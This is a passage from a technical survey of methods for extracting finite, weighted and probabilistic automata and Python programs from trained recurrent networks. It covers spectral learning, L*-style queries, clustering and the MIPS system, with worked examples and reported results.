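When training stopped early, L* failed to extract valid DFAs from LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7, and its results on languages 5 and 6 varied widely. Clustering was more stable. On the bracket languages, it gave more accurate machines than L*, and some of the DFAs L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50 per cent. Dave and colleagues observed that L* depended heavily on the first counterexamples it received, which was a particular problem with brackets.

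They conclude that clustering is the more stable method, especially for imperfect networks. This is a good reason to prefer clustering when the aim is to recover the language. But they measured accuracy, not fidelity, and a faithful copy of an imperfect network must reproduce its mistakes. Some of the 200-state machines may therefore describe their networks better than the small ones do. Clustering also had two advantages over L*, since the number of clusters limits the size of the machine and they used the validation set to choose the best of several. Weiss and colleagues did measure agreement and found L* clearly ahead of k-means on LSTMs, though their networks were larger and had mostly been trained to high accuracy.

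### Splitting regions with a plane

The most recent variant of the method simplifies the way it splits regions. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, a paper presented in October 2025, replaced the support vector machine with a flat boundary that requires no training. If the hidden vectors h1 and h2 are in conflict, the boundary passes through their midpoint at a right angle to the line between them. Every vector in the region then goes with whichever of h1 and h2 is nearer:

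z = h2 − h1, b = −z · (h1 + h2)/2, and a vector h belongs with h2 if z · h + b > 0.

If a region contains both accepting and rejecting vectors, the algorithm splits it, placing the boundary between the vector that revealed the conflict and the average of the others. It looks for conflicts by trying strings in order, up to the length of the longest training strings. It stops after ten splits without a counterexample, after ten seconds, or once the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample.

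Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this on the Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages, using one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 16 units. The extracted DFA matched the network on all test strings for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The test strings, like the training strings, had at most 15 symbols, so the results do not cover longer strings, on which networks tend to drift.

Several of the networks had not learned their target language, and the extraction reproduced their errors. On Tomita 5, both the LSTM and the GRU classified 83 per cent of strings correctly, but half of the strings they accepted were not in the language. The extracted four-state DFAs matched the networks perfectly. A machine that accepted every string of even length would get the same scores, so the networks may have learned little more than to check for even length.

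The clearest failure was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA for this language has to remember the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The LSTM was 99 per cent accurate, but after ten seconds the extracted machine had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68 per cent of strings. L* was still receiving corrections when the time ran out.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also ran their algorithm with support vector machines in place of the flat boundary. This was slower for both types of network, and the difference was statistically significant. On Tomita 3, for example, extraction from the LSTM took 8.1 seconds instead of 3.4. However, most runs reached the ten-second limit with either method, so the total times are hard to compare. Starting from a k-means partition instead of a single region reduced the number of splits but saved no time, because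 the clustering took as long as the splits it replaced.

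## Weighted automata and spectral extraction

Many recurrent networks output a number rather than accepting or rejecting a string. A language model gives every string a probability, and a sentiment classifier scores how positive a text is. Weiss and colleagues turned their bracket-predicting GRU into an acceptor by setting a threshold, but this treats a string that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) preserves the difference by assigning each string a number.

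A WFA with r states has a vector α of r initial weights, a vector β of r final weights, and an r × r matrix A_σ of transition weights for each symbol σ. The value of a string w with symbols w_1 to w_n is

f(w) = αᵀ A_{w1} A_{w2} … A_{wn} β.

The automaton starts with the row vector αᵀ and multiplies it by one matrix for each symbol it reads. The vector at each step is its configuration. After the last symbol, the automaton multiplies the configuration by β to get a single number. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

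A DFA is a special case of a WFA in which the configuration has a single 1 that marks the current state, and each row of each matrix has a single 1 that marks the next state. For parity, α = (1, 0), β = (0, 1), A_0 leaves the configuration unchanged and A_1 swaps its two entries. In other WFAs, several entries of the configuration can be non-zero at once, so the memory is the whole vector rather than a single state.

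### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function f is an infinite table H with a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v. Its entry H(u, v) is f(uv). It has the same layout as the observation table in L*, but with numbers in place of accept and reject. The rank of H is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give every other row. Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974 proved that some WFA computes f exactly when H has finite rank, and that the rank equals the number of states of the smallest such WFA.

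If a WFA with r states computes f, then f(uv) is the configuration after u multiplied by the column vector A_v β. Every row of H is therefore a weighted sum of r fixed rows, one per state, with the entries of the configuration as weights, so H has rank at most r. This is one half of the proof, and the other half constructs a WFA from H.

This theorem resembles the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which counts distinct rows, but the rank can be smaller than that count. The L* table for Tomita 4 had four distinct rows, 111, 110, 100 and 000. The row 000 adds nothing to the rank, so a WFA needs only three states for this language. The WFA represents the dead end by an all-zero configuration, which stays at zero whatever symbols follow.

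### The spectral algorithm

The spectral algorithm builds a WFA from a finite block of the Hankel matrix. When the function comes from a trained network, it works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes. Both include the empty string, and every prefix of a chosen prefix is also in the set.
2. Run the network on each prefix u joined to each suffix v, and store the outputs in a matrix H. For each symbol σ, run it on all the strings uσv and store the outputs in H_σ.
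3. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UDVᵀ. The diagonal matrix D holds the singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes to the table. Keep the r largest and set P = U_r D_r and S = V_rᵀ, so that PS is close to H.
4. Solve for the weights: αᵀ = h_ε S⁺, β = P⁺ h^ε and A_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺. Here h_ε is the row of H for the empty prefix, h^ε is the column for the empty suffix, and the sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution when a matrix has no ordinary inverse.

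Each row of P is the configuration after one prefix, and each column of S gives the final weights for one suffix. Reading σ between the prefix and suffix multiplies the configuration by A_σ, so H_σ = P A_σ S, and multiplying by the pseudo-inverses of P and S gives the formula for A_σ. The result is exact if f has finite rank and the chosen block has the same rank as the full table. For a trained network neither is likely to hold, and r then determines how close the approximation is.

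Suppose, for example, that f counts the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s. With the empty string and 1 as both prefixes and suffixes, the tables are

H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]] and H_1 = [[1, 2], [2, 3]].

The bottom right entry of H_1, for example, is f(111) = 3. H has rank 2, so there is nothing to cut off, and any exact factorization will do. The simplest takes P = H and S as the identity matrix. The inverse of H is [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], which gives

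A_1 = H⁻¹H_1 = [[0, −1], [1, 2]], α = (0, 1), β = (1, 0).

A 0 doesn't change the count, so H_0 = H and A_0 is the identity matrix.

| String | Configuration | Value |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 11 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| 111 | (3, 4) | 3 |

The algorithm used strings of at most three symbols, but this WFA is correct on every string because A_1 always takes the configuration (n, n + 1) to (n + 1, n + 2). No DFA can do this, even with an output for each state, because it has finitely many states and the count has no upper limit. If A_0 subtracts 1 from the count, two weighted states can also compute the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. The result is zero exactly when the string has equally many 0s and 1s, a property that no DFA can recognize.

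### States as directions

In the counting example, the two entries of the configuration are the values f would have if the string ended now and if one more 1 followed. A different factorization of H gives another WFA for the same function, with α = (1, 0), A_1 = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and β = (0, 1). Its configuration after n 1s is (1, n), a constant and the count. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing αᵀ, A_σ and β with αᵀQ, Q⁻¹A_σQ and Q⁻¹β leaves the WFA's value on every string unchanged. The states are only a choice of axes, not separate situations the automaton can be in, so it makes little sense to ask what "state 2" of a spectral WFA means.

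The number of dimensions of the smallest WFA and the linear relations between its configurations do not depend on that choice. The number of dimensions is the number of independent quantities the network must remember to produce its outputs. The linear relations express more than a DFA can, since in a DFA two strings either lead to the same state or don't. In the counting WFA, for example, the configuration after 11 is twice the configuration after 1 minus the one after the empty string, so f(11v) = 2f(1v) − f(v) for every continuation v.

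Linear algebra can also be used to sum a WFA's values over infinitely many strings. If the WFA computes probabilities and A is the sum of its symbol matrices, the total probability of all strings that begin with w is αᵀA_w(I − A)⁻¹β, provided that the powers of A shrink to zero. For an ordinary language-model RNN, this total is the product of the next-symbol probabilities along w. For a network that only scores complete strings, one would have to add up the scores of all continuations of w.

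*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard choice of axes, the singular value automaton. Each axis corresponds to one singular value of the full Hankel matrix, so the singular values show which directions contribute most. This automaton exists only if the infinite matrix has a singular value decomposition, which excludes the counting function because its values grow without limit.

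### Linear recurrent networks are weighted automata

A WFA updates a vector of numbers after every symbol, so it is a kind of recurrent network. In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) proved that every WFA with n states has an equivalent linear second-order RNN with n hidden units, and that every such RNN that reads symbols has an equivalent WFA of the same size. An ordinary second-order RNN multiplies the old hidden state by the current symbol's weight matrix and then applies a function such as the sigmoid. A linear one leaves this function out, so its update is the same as a WFA's.

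Extraction from such a network is trivial, because its hidden state is the configuration and its weights are the transition matrices. The theorem doesn't cover the nonlinear networks that people usually train. For instance, the sigmoid units in Omlin and Giles's construction correct small errors at each step, which a linear update can't do.

Rabusseau and colleagues used the equivalence to learn linear networks from data, including networks that read vectors of real numbers instead of symbols. In one experiment, they tried to learn a random linear network with 5 units, training on sequences of up to 5 vectors and testing on sequences of 6. The spectral method came close to the target given enough data, while LSTMs with 20 units did poorly. Gradient descent on a linear second-order network always failed from a random start, but usually improved the spectral solution when started from it. This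 test favours the spectral method because the data came from a linear network. The LSTMs did well on a simple addition task. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020) later scaled the algorithm up to much larger Hankel matrices in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*.

### Spectral extraction from trained networks

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) applies the spectral algorithm to ordinary nonlinear RNNs. The method needs only the network's outputs. It generates random strings, adds all their prefixes to one set and all their suffixes to the other, and fills the tables by querying the network.

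They trained networks with two GRU layers on 48 artificial datasets from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata, whose targets had 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. They then extracted WFAs of rank 1 to 100, using up to 1,400 prefixes and up to 1,400 suffixes. The first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to likely strings. The WFA's perplexity was close to the network's on all but two datasets. The second measure compared the WFA's five most likely next symbols with the network's, and a score of 1 means the WFA's choices were as good as the network's. Of the 47 datasets in their detailed results, 28 scored above 0.9 and 12 scored below 0.8. The lowest score was 0.44.

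The two measures can give very different results. On dataset 34, the WFA's perplexity was almost identical to the network's, but its best next-symbol score was 0.57. The WFA also gave 41 per cent of the test strings negative values, which cannot be probabilities. Ayache and colleagues replaced these values with 10⁻³⁰ when they computed perplexity. Their formula weights each string by its probability, so errors on improbable strings hardly count, and they argue that the negative values fall on strings to which the network assigns extremely low probability. The next-symbol score is therefore the more demanding test. Both sets of figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each dataset and measure, Ayache and colleagues report the rank and table size that did best on the test data.

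They also extracted WFAs from networks trained on English verbs, spelled letter by letter, and on fuel-consumption readings from trucks. They examined the effect of rank in detail in four cases, two artificial and two real, and found that around 25 states were often enough for a good approximation. For one artificial dataset, a five-state WFA came within 0.2 per cent of the network's perplexity and scored 0.998 on the next-symbol test. Ayache and colleagues acknowledge that larger WFAs are hard to read because a string can take many weighted paths through them at once, so they let the user choose a lower rank and accept a rougher approximation.

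### The best automaton of a given size

Lowering the rank by cutting off singular values does not generally give the best automaton of that size. By a 1936 theorem of Eckart and Young, the truncated decomposition is the closest matrix of rank k to H in spectral norm, and the error equals the largest singular value left out. But Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, point out that the truncated matrix need not be a Hankel matrix.

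For example, the counting function has the table [[0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]] when the prefixes and suffixes are the empty string, 1 and 11. If we keep only the table's largest singular value, the entry for the empty prefix and the suffix 11 becomes 1.65, while the entry for the prefix 1 and the suffix 1 becomes 2.03. Both entries should equal f(11), so no function has the truncated table. The spectral formulas still return a WFA, but its table differs from the truncated one, and the guarantee no longer applies to that WFA.

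Adamyan, Arov and Krein solved this problem in 1971 for alphabets with one letter. They proved that if the infinite table has finite rank, some Hankel matrix of rank k is as close to it in spectral norm as the truncated matrix is. In the difference between the table and this Hankel matrix, the column for the empty suffix lists the k-state WFA's errors on all strings. No column of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's spectral norm, so the total squared error is at most the square of the first singular value left out.

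In 2021 Lacroce and colleagues used this theory to extract a k-state WFA from a black-box language model. A network's Hankel matrix may have infinite rank, so they approximated it by matrices of increasing finite rank. They proved that the resulting WFAs approach the best possible one. In 2023 Lacroce and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that shrinks a given WFA optimally if the powers of its transition matrix tend to zero.

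Both results cover only one-letter alphabets, where strings differ only in length and the network is in effect a single sequence of numbers. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) takes up larger alphabets. Marzouk and de la Higuera have a weaker positive result for larger alphabets. If the network's values form a valid probability distribution, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference, over all strings, between the values that the network and a probabilistic automaton assign to the same string. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the algorithm can list strings until the remaining ones are too improbable to matter. This could take very long, and the problem is NP-hard even for strings of limited length.

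### Using counterexamples to extend the table

The method of Ayache and colleagues chooses its prefixes and suffixes once and doesn't look for counterexamples, strings on which the WFA is wrong. Balle and Mohri had already extended L* to weighted automata in 2015. In their version, the table is closed when the row of every extended prefix is a weighted sum of the listed rows, and each counterexample adds to the table. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) applies this algorithm to RNNs and uses the hidden states to find counterexamples.

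They fit a function p that predicts the WFA's configuration after a string from the network's hidden state after the same string. The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, beginning with the empty one:

1. Take the candidate with the highest priority. If the network and the WFA differ by at least 0.05 on it, return it as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, check whether p still fits the strings tried so far, and fit it again if it does not.
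3. Count the tried strings that p places close to this one. If there are more than M, drop the candidate. If not, add its one-symbol extensions to the queue. Their priority is higher the further the candidate lies from everything already tried.

The search accepts the WFA when the queue is empty or when it reaches a string longer than 20 symbols. The hidden states only affect which strings the algorithm tries, as in the DFA method of Weiss and colleagues, and the weights come from the network's outputs.

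Okudono and colleagues generated random WFAs with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols, trained two-layer LSTMs on their values, which lay between 0 and 1, and extracted new WFAs from the LSTMs. They compared their regression-based search with one that tries strings in order of length. The two performed about equally well when the training strings were uniformly random. With M = 5, the regression-based search took 6,400 seconds on average and had a mean squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ against the network, or a typical error of about 0.02. The simpler search, when it tried up to 5,000 further strings per query, took 6,500 seconds and had a mean squared error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴.

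The regression method did better when the training strings excluded certain patterns, such as a symbol that returns after a different one (aba). In that setting, it had the lowest average error of all the versions when M = 2. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from strings the network never saw in training, on which its outputs are arbitrary. However, someone looking for the network's mistakes may want to include such strings.

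They also trained an LSTM on a weighted version of balanced parentheses, in which a string's value is 1 − (1/2)^N if its deepest nesting has N levels and 0 if it is unbalanced. The WFA extracted with M = 5 handled nesting to depth one, and the one extracted with M = 15 handled nesting to depth two. After removing negligible weights, they could read both as ordinary state diagrams. In the first experiment, the extracted WFAs were larger than the originals, averaging 38 states for originals with 20 states and 15 symbols. They still ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor.

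In October 2025, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud outlined an algorithm in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* that builds a WFA by singular value decomposition and compares it with a second automaton built from a partition of the hidden space. When the two disagree on a string, the algorithm checks the string against the network, as in the method of Weiss and colleagues, but if the WFA is wrong, it adds the string's prefixes and suffixes to the Hankel table. Wickramasinghe and colleagues had not implemented the algorithm, so there is no evidence yet that it does better than the regression method.

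### Probabilistic automata with a tolerance

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) avoided negative values and multiple paths by extracting a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). Like a DFA, a PDFA has one next state for each state and symbol, so a reader can follow a string through it one state at a time. Each state also gives a probability to every possible next symbol and to the end of the string.

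Their algorithm adapts L*. Each entry of the table is the probability of a suffix's last symbol, given the prefix and the rest of the suffix. Probabilities of whole strings would make different prefixes look alike, because they are close to zero for all long strings. A trained network almost never gives exactly equal probabilities after two different prefixes, so the algorithm treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t.

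Equality within a tolerance t is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm therefore cannot just group matching rows together. It starts from a rough grouping and splits groups until all rows in a group match each other and each symbol leads from each group to only one group. The resulting automaton's next-symbol probabilities are within t of the network's for every prefix in the table, even if the user stops the extraction early.

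Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs against three alternatives, including the spectral method of Ayache and colleagues and n-grams, which predict the next symbol from only the last few. Three of the test languages (UHL 1 to 3) were small, artificial languages that require memory of the whole string. Ten others came from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol, and included text, software and biological data. The table shows how often each model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's, with the number of states in brackets.

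| Language | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| UHL 1 | 0.0% (9) | 0.0% (80) | 12.9% |
| UHL 2 | 0.0% (5) | 0.2% (49) | 12.0% |
| UHL 3 | 0.0% (4) | 0.0% (44) | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% (4,988) | 5.3% (150) | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 1 | 9.3% (152) | 31.9% (12) | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% (962) | 26.3% (7) | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 | 30.1% (4,999) | 45.3% (450) | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% (4,992) | 30.3% (44) | 12.3% |
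| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% (4,999) | 53.1% (100) | 7.9% |

For the three artificial languages, the PDFAs had exactly the right structure. The best spectral WFAs made nearly the same predictions but were much larger than necessary. A PDFA is itself a WFA, so 4 to 9 states would have been enough for the target languages. The extra dimensions probably fit small irregularities in the network, or came from choosing the rank with the best score.

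On six of the ten SPiCe languages, n-grams were clearly the closest to the network. The n-gram tables had up to about 187,000 entries, estimated from five million samples, and n-grams work well when the next symbol depends mainly on recent ones. On these six languages, the PDFA extraction reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes before finishing.

The choice of t can greatly affect the result. On SPiCe 1, with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted a PDFA with a single state, which disagreed with the network on 37.6 per cent of predictions. With t = 0.05, and without the cutoffs that normally exclude improbable strings, it produced the PDFA in the table, which has 152 states and disagreed on 9.3 per cent.

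### Weighted automata for text classifiers

Filling a Hankel table for every symbol becomes impractical with a vocabulary of thousands of words. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, returned to clustering instead. They recorded the class probabilities that a text classifier outputs after every word and grouped them with k-means, making each cluster a state. When a word leads from one cluster to several others, a DFA can keep only the most frequent transition, but a WFA can keep them all, weighted by frequency.

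The main difficulty is that most words are rare. One of their datasets, a collection of news titles, has 205,927 words and a vocabulary of 20,317. Using Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, they estimated that the median word occurs about twice. With 40 states, the transition matrix of a word that occurs twice has data in at most two rows, and the other rows, at least 38, must be filled before the WFA can read new sentences.

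Wei and colleagues fill a missing row partly with the transitions that the same word caused from other states, giving more weight to states with similar class probabilities. They put the rest of the weight on staying in the current state, because many words barely change the classifier's output. Suppose that a word has led from state 1 to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2 to each of them once. The word has never occurred in state 3, whose class probabilities are closer to those of state 1, so transitions from state 1 count double. The weighted counts are 3 for state 1 and 7 for state 2. If half of the weight goes to staying in state 3, its row becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

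They tested this on two LSTM classifiers. One sorted news titles into seven topics with 81 per cent accuracy, and the other detected toxic comments with 90 per cent accuracy. The table gives the share of test texts that the WFA and the network classified the same way.

| How the missing rows were filled | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal weights for all states | 60% | 86% |
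| Similar states and staying put | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with two further additions | 84% | 94% |

One addition increases the probability that each word leaves the state unchanged, so earlier words affect the WFA's state for longer. The other records more transitions by running the network on sentences in which some words are replaced with synonyms or an unknown-word marker.

The agreement is high, but the filled rows are guesses about what the network would do, and the way of filling them changed the result by up to 54 percentage points. The only comparisons were with cruder ways of filling the same rows. A model that ignores word order might also agree with these classifiers on most texts, so the figures don't show how much of the agreement depends on the automaton's states. These states are easier to interpret than the directions of a spectral WFA because each one stands for a typical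 set of class probabilities. However, the automaton for news titles has a 40 × 40 matrix for each of about 20,000 words, about 32 million weights in all, far too many for a person to check.

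## From hidden states to Python code

An extracted automaton is a table of transitions, while a program keeps its memory in named variables and gives a rule for updating them. The program can be short even when the rule covers many cases, including ones that nobody has listed.

Suppose a machine reads whole numbers from 0 to 99 and, after each one, outputs the sum of the last five. It has to remember all five numbers, so a table would need 100^5 (ten billion) states. A program needs only five variables and one line of addition, and it also works for numbers above 99.

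*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, or "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis", a system that writes such programs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. MIPS trains an RNN on a task, simplifies the network, turns it into a finite-state machine, and looks for formulas that reproduce the machine's table. The result is a short Python function.

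### Looking for a small network

In these networks, the update function f and the output function g are small feed-forward networks with ReLU units. Five numbers determine each network's size: the number of hidden units, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS allows about 75 million combinations and sorts them from simple to complex. The depth of g counts most in this ordering, followed by the depth of f, the number of hidden units, the width of g and the width of f.

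MIPS starts near the simple end of the list and trains five networks, each from different random starting weights, at every size it tries. If none of them gets a full test batch of 65,536 samples right, it moves about 19 per cent further along the list. After the first success, it goes back and uses binary search to look for the earliest size that works. This is sure to find it only if every later size also works, which isn't guaranteed because a later entry can have more hidden units but a narrower g. The final network is therefore small, but may not be the smallest that works.

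The number of hidden units often matched the memory the task requires. To output the number from k steps earlier, the network needed k + 1 hidden units, one for the current number and one for each of the k before it. Sixteen of the 62 tasks in the benchmark needed only one hidden unit, and the largest network had 81.

For parity, MIPS found a network with one hidden unit and a program that keeps a single bit, whereas the 100-unit network of van Rossem and Saxe kept many redundant states. MIPS selects simple networks to explain, so its program may not describe what a larger network trained on the same task stores.

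### Changing the axes of the hidden state

Even a very small trained network usually has weights that look random. One reason is that many sets of weights give the same outputs. Suppose that f is linear, f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, and that g begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix U. For any invertible matrix A, we can make the following replacements:

W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, b → Ab, U → UA⁻¹.

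The hidden state is then Ah instead of h at every step, and g receives UA⁻¹Ah = Uh, exactly as before. This is the same freedom that allows a weighted automaton to have many equivalent sets of axes. Random starting weights pick one of these versions arbitrarily, and MIPS uses five "normalizers" to move to a simpler one:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
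2. The Jordan normal form makes W as close to diagonal as possible. With a diagonal W, each hidden variable is updated separately from the others.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains after step 2 to simplify V, so that each input enters as few variables as possible.
4. De-biasing removes the part of the constant b that W would erase at the next step anyway, and adjusts g to compensate.
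5. Quantization rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.

Step 2 can't always reach a diagonal matrix. A network that remembers recent numbers has to pass each one from variable to variable, and no choice of axes makes the matrix that does this diagonal. The Jordan form represents this passing with 1s just above the diagonal, but it is very sensitive to small errors. The matrix [[0, 1], [δ, 0]] is already in Jordan form if δ is 0, but if δ is 0.0001, its exact Jordan form is a diagonal matrix with the entries 0.01 and −0.01. Trained weights are never exact, so MIPS treats deviations below a threshold of 0.7 as zero. If f is not linear, MIPS computes the transformations as though the ReLUs were absent.

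Only the rounding step can change what the network computes. For example, a network might add up its inputs with a recurrent weight of 0.9999 instead of 1. On ten whole numbers up to 99, its total is off by less than 0.5, so rounding the output gives the right answer. On a thousand numbers that average 50, its total is about 2,400 below the correct 50,000. Rounding the weight to 1 gives a program that is right on both lists, so it adds more accurately than the network but doesn't reproduce the network's errors.

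Michaud and colleagues use a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers to show what the normalizers do. MIPS produced one program from this network without normalizers and another with them. The preprint's caption swaps the two programs, and the journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), corrects the error. The table gives the rule that updates each variable when the program reads a number x. The columns on what each variable stores come from following a single input through each program.

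| Variable | Rule without normalizers | What it stores | Rule with normalizers | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c − b + 190 | 198 minus the numbers one and two steps back | x | The current number |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | The sum of the last five, plus the number one step back, minus 11 | a | The number one step back |
| c | b − e + 8 | The sum of the four numbers before the current one, minus 3 | b | The number two steps back |
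| d | e − b − x + 472 | 483 minus the sum of the last five | c | The number three steps back |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | The numbers one and four steps back, added together | d | The number four steps back |
| Output | 483 − d | | a + b + c + d + e | |

The two programs give the same output on every list. They also store the same information, because each of the last five numbers can be computed from the variables of the first program (the current number, for instance, is 480 − c − d). They differ only in their choice of axes. Both fit the network equally well, so we can't conclude from the first program that the network keeps a running total in d, or from the second that it computes the total only when it needs it.

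The normalizers don't always find the variables a person would choose. One benchmark task simulates an object moved by a force, where each input adds to the velocity and the velocity adds to the position. The program's two variables for this task are the previous position and the negated velocity, and its output line combines them to get the current position.

### From hidden vectors to whole numbers and bits

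The next stage turns the hidden vectors into discrete values. Michaud and colleagues ran each network on its training examples and found two common patterns. When a network had to remember whole numbers, its hidden vectors usually lay on a regular grid, or lattice. When it had to remember bits, they fell into a few tight clusters.

A lattice in one dimension is a row of evenly spaced points, some of which may be missing from the data. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a hidden unit that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbors are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, so the spacing is their greatest common divisor, 1.5. With an offset of 0.2, the values are 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 would correspond to 4.7, which never occurred. The offset is partly arbitrary, because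 an offset of 1.7 with the integers 0, 1, 3 and 4 would work just as well. Arbitrary choices like this explain why MIPS programs contain odd constants such as 198 and 483.

In two dimensions, the spacing becomes a pair of vectors that span one cell of the grid. MIPS computes the areas of many parallelograms formed by the observed points, and the greatest common divisor of these areas is the area of a single cell. It finds a cell of that size by repeatedly dividing the areas with remainder and applying each step to the vectors as well. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1) span a parallelogram of area 2, and (3, 1) and (0, 1) span one of area 3. Subtracting the first area from the second leaves 1, and subtracting (2, 1) from (3, 1) gives (1, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a cell of area 1, so they generate the whole grid. The same method works in more dimensions, with volumes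 instead of areas.

Hidden vectors from a trained network lie only near a lattice, so the division has to stop when the remainder is small rather than exactly zero. MIPS tries many thresholds for the remainder and many sizes for the region it takes points from. It keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining error. An easier method works when f is linear. An input from j steps ago then contributes W^jV times its value to the hidden state, so MIPS computes V, WV, W²V and so on directly from the weights and keeps the largest ones. In a network that adds the last two numbers, only V and WV are clearly different from zero.

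To describe hidden states with bits, MIPS has to decide which combination of bits each cluster stands for. Four clusters can represent two bits, and there are 24 ways to assign the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them. MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This works for three bits, with 40,320 assignments, but four bits would need about 21 trillion. The bit labels therefore come from the search for a short program rather than from the positions of the clusters. The clusters for two bits only sometimes formed a parallelogram with one bit along each side.

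### From tables to formulas

Once every hidden vector is a list of integers or bits, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS then looks for a formula that reproduces each table.

MIPS can always turn a table of bits into a formula by listing every combination of inputs that gives a 1 and joining them with "or". If the order of the inputs makes no difference, it also writes a formula that depends only on how many of them are 1. It returns the shortest formula it has, which can still be longer than necessary. For example, one task is to decide whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a 1 is odd. A person would write the update as a XOR (b AND c), but the MIPS program has four cases joined by "or".

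Bitwise AND takes two strings and outputs 1 at each position where both have a 1, so it requires no memory of earlier positions. The extracted program still has four states. One is for a pair of 0s, one is for a pair of 1s, and the other two are for a pair with exactly one 1. Which of those two the program enters depends on whether the previous pair was two 0s. (The first position is treated as if two 0s came before it.) The two states are redundant, and presumably exist because the network's single hidden unit keeps a trace of the previous pair. MIPS doesn't minimize the machine, so both states remain in the program, whereas a query method would have merged them.

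Given a table of integers, MIPS first checks whether a linear formula fits and rounds its coefficients. If the function is not linear, MIPS tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from the variables and constants with operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder, absolute value and a test for zero. It accepts a formula that is correct on 100 data points. If it finds none within its computing limit, it returns the first variable unchanged, so the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

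A formula can cover cases missing from the table it came from. The program for a running total starts its variable at 884, subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the variable. When the total exceeds 884, the variable becomes negative but the output is still correct, even if no training list reached such a total. For lists with totals that high, the program only predicts what the network would do.

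### Binary addition

Michaud and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each per step, starting with the lowest. The roughly 10,000 hidden vectors they recorded formed four clusters. In the labelling that gave the shortest program, one bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. The program updates them as follows:

- The new output digit is 1 if an odd number of the carry and the two input digits are 1.
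- The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1.

Electronic circuits called ripple-carry adders use the same method. The table shows the program adding 3 and 3, both 011 in binary.

| Step | Digits read | Carry before | Output digit | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output digits, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1 and 1, which is 110 in binary, or 6. Including the start, where both bits are 0, this sum visits all four clusters.

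Michaud and colleagues then proved the program correct by rewriting it in Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and adding statements for the prover to check. The final statement is that the output equals the sum of the two 10-digit binary numbers. The key intermediate statement, which holds at every step, is that there was a carry from the previous position if at least one of its input digits was 1, except when exactly one was 1 and the output digit was also 1. This lets Dafny verify the loop one step at a time.

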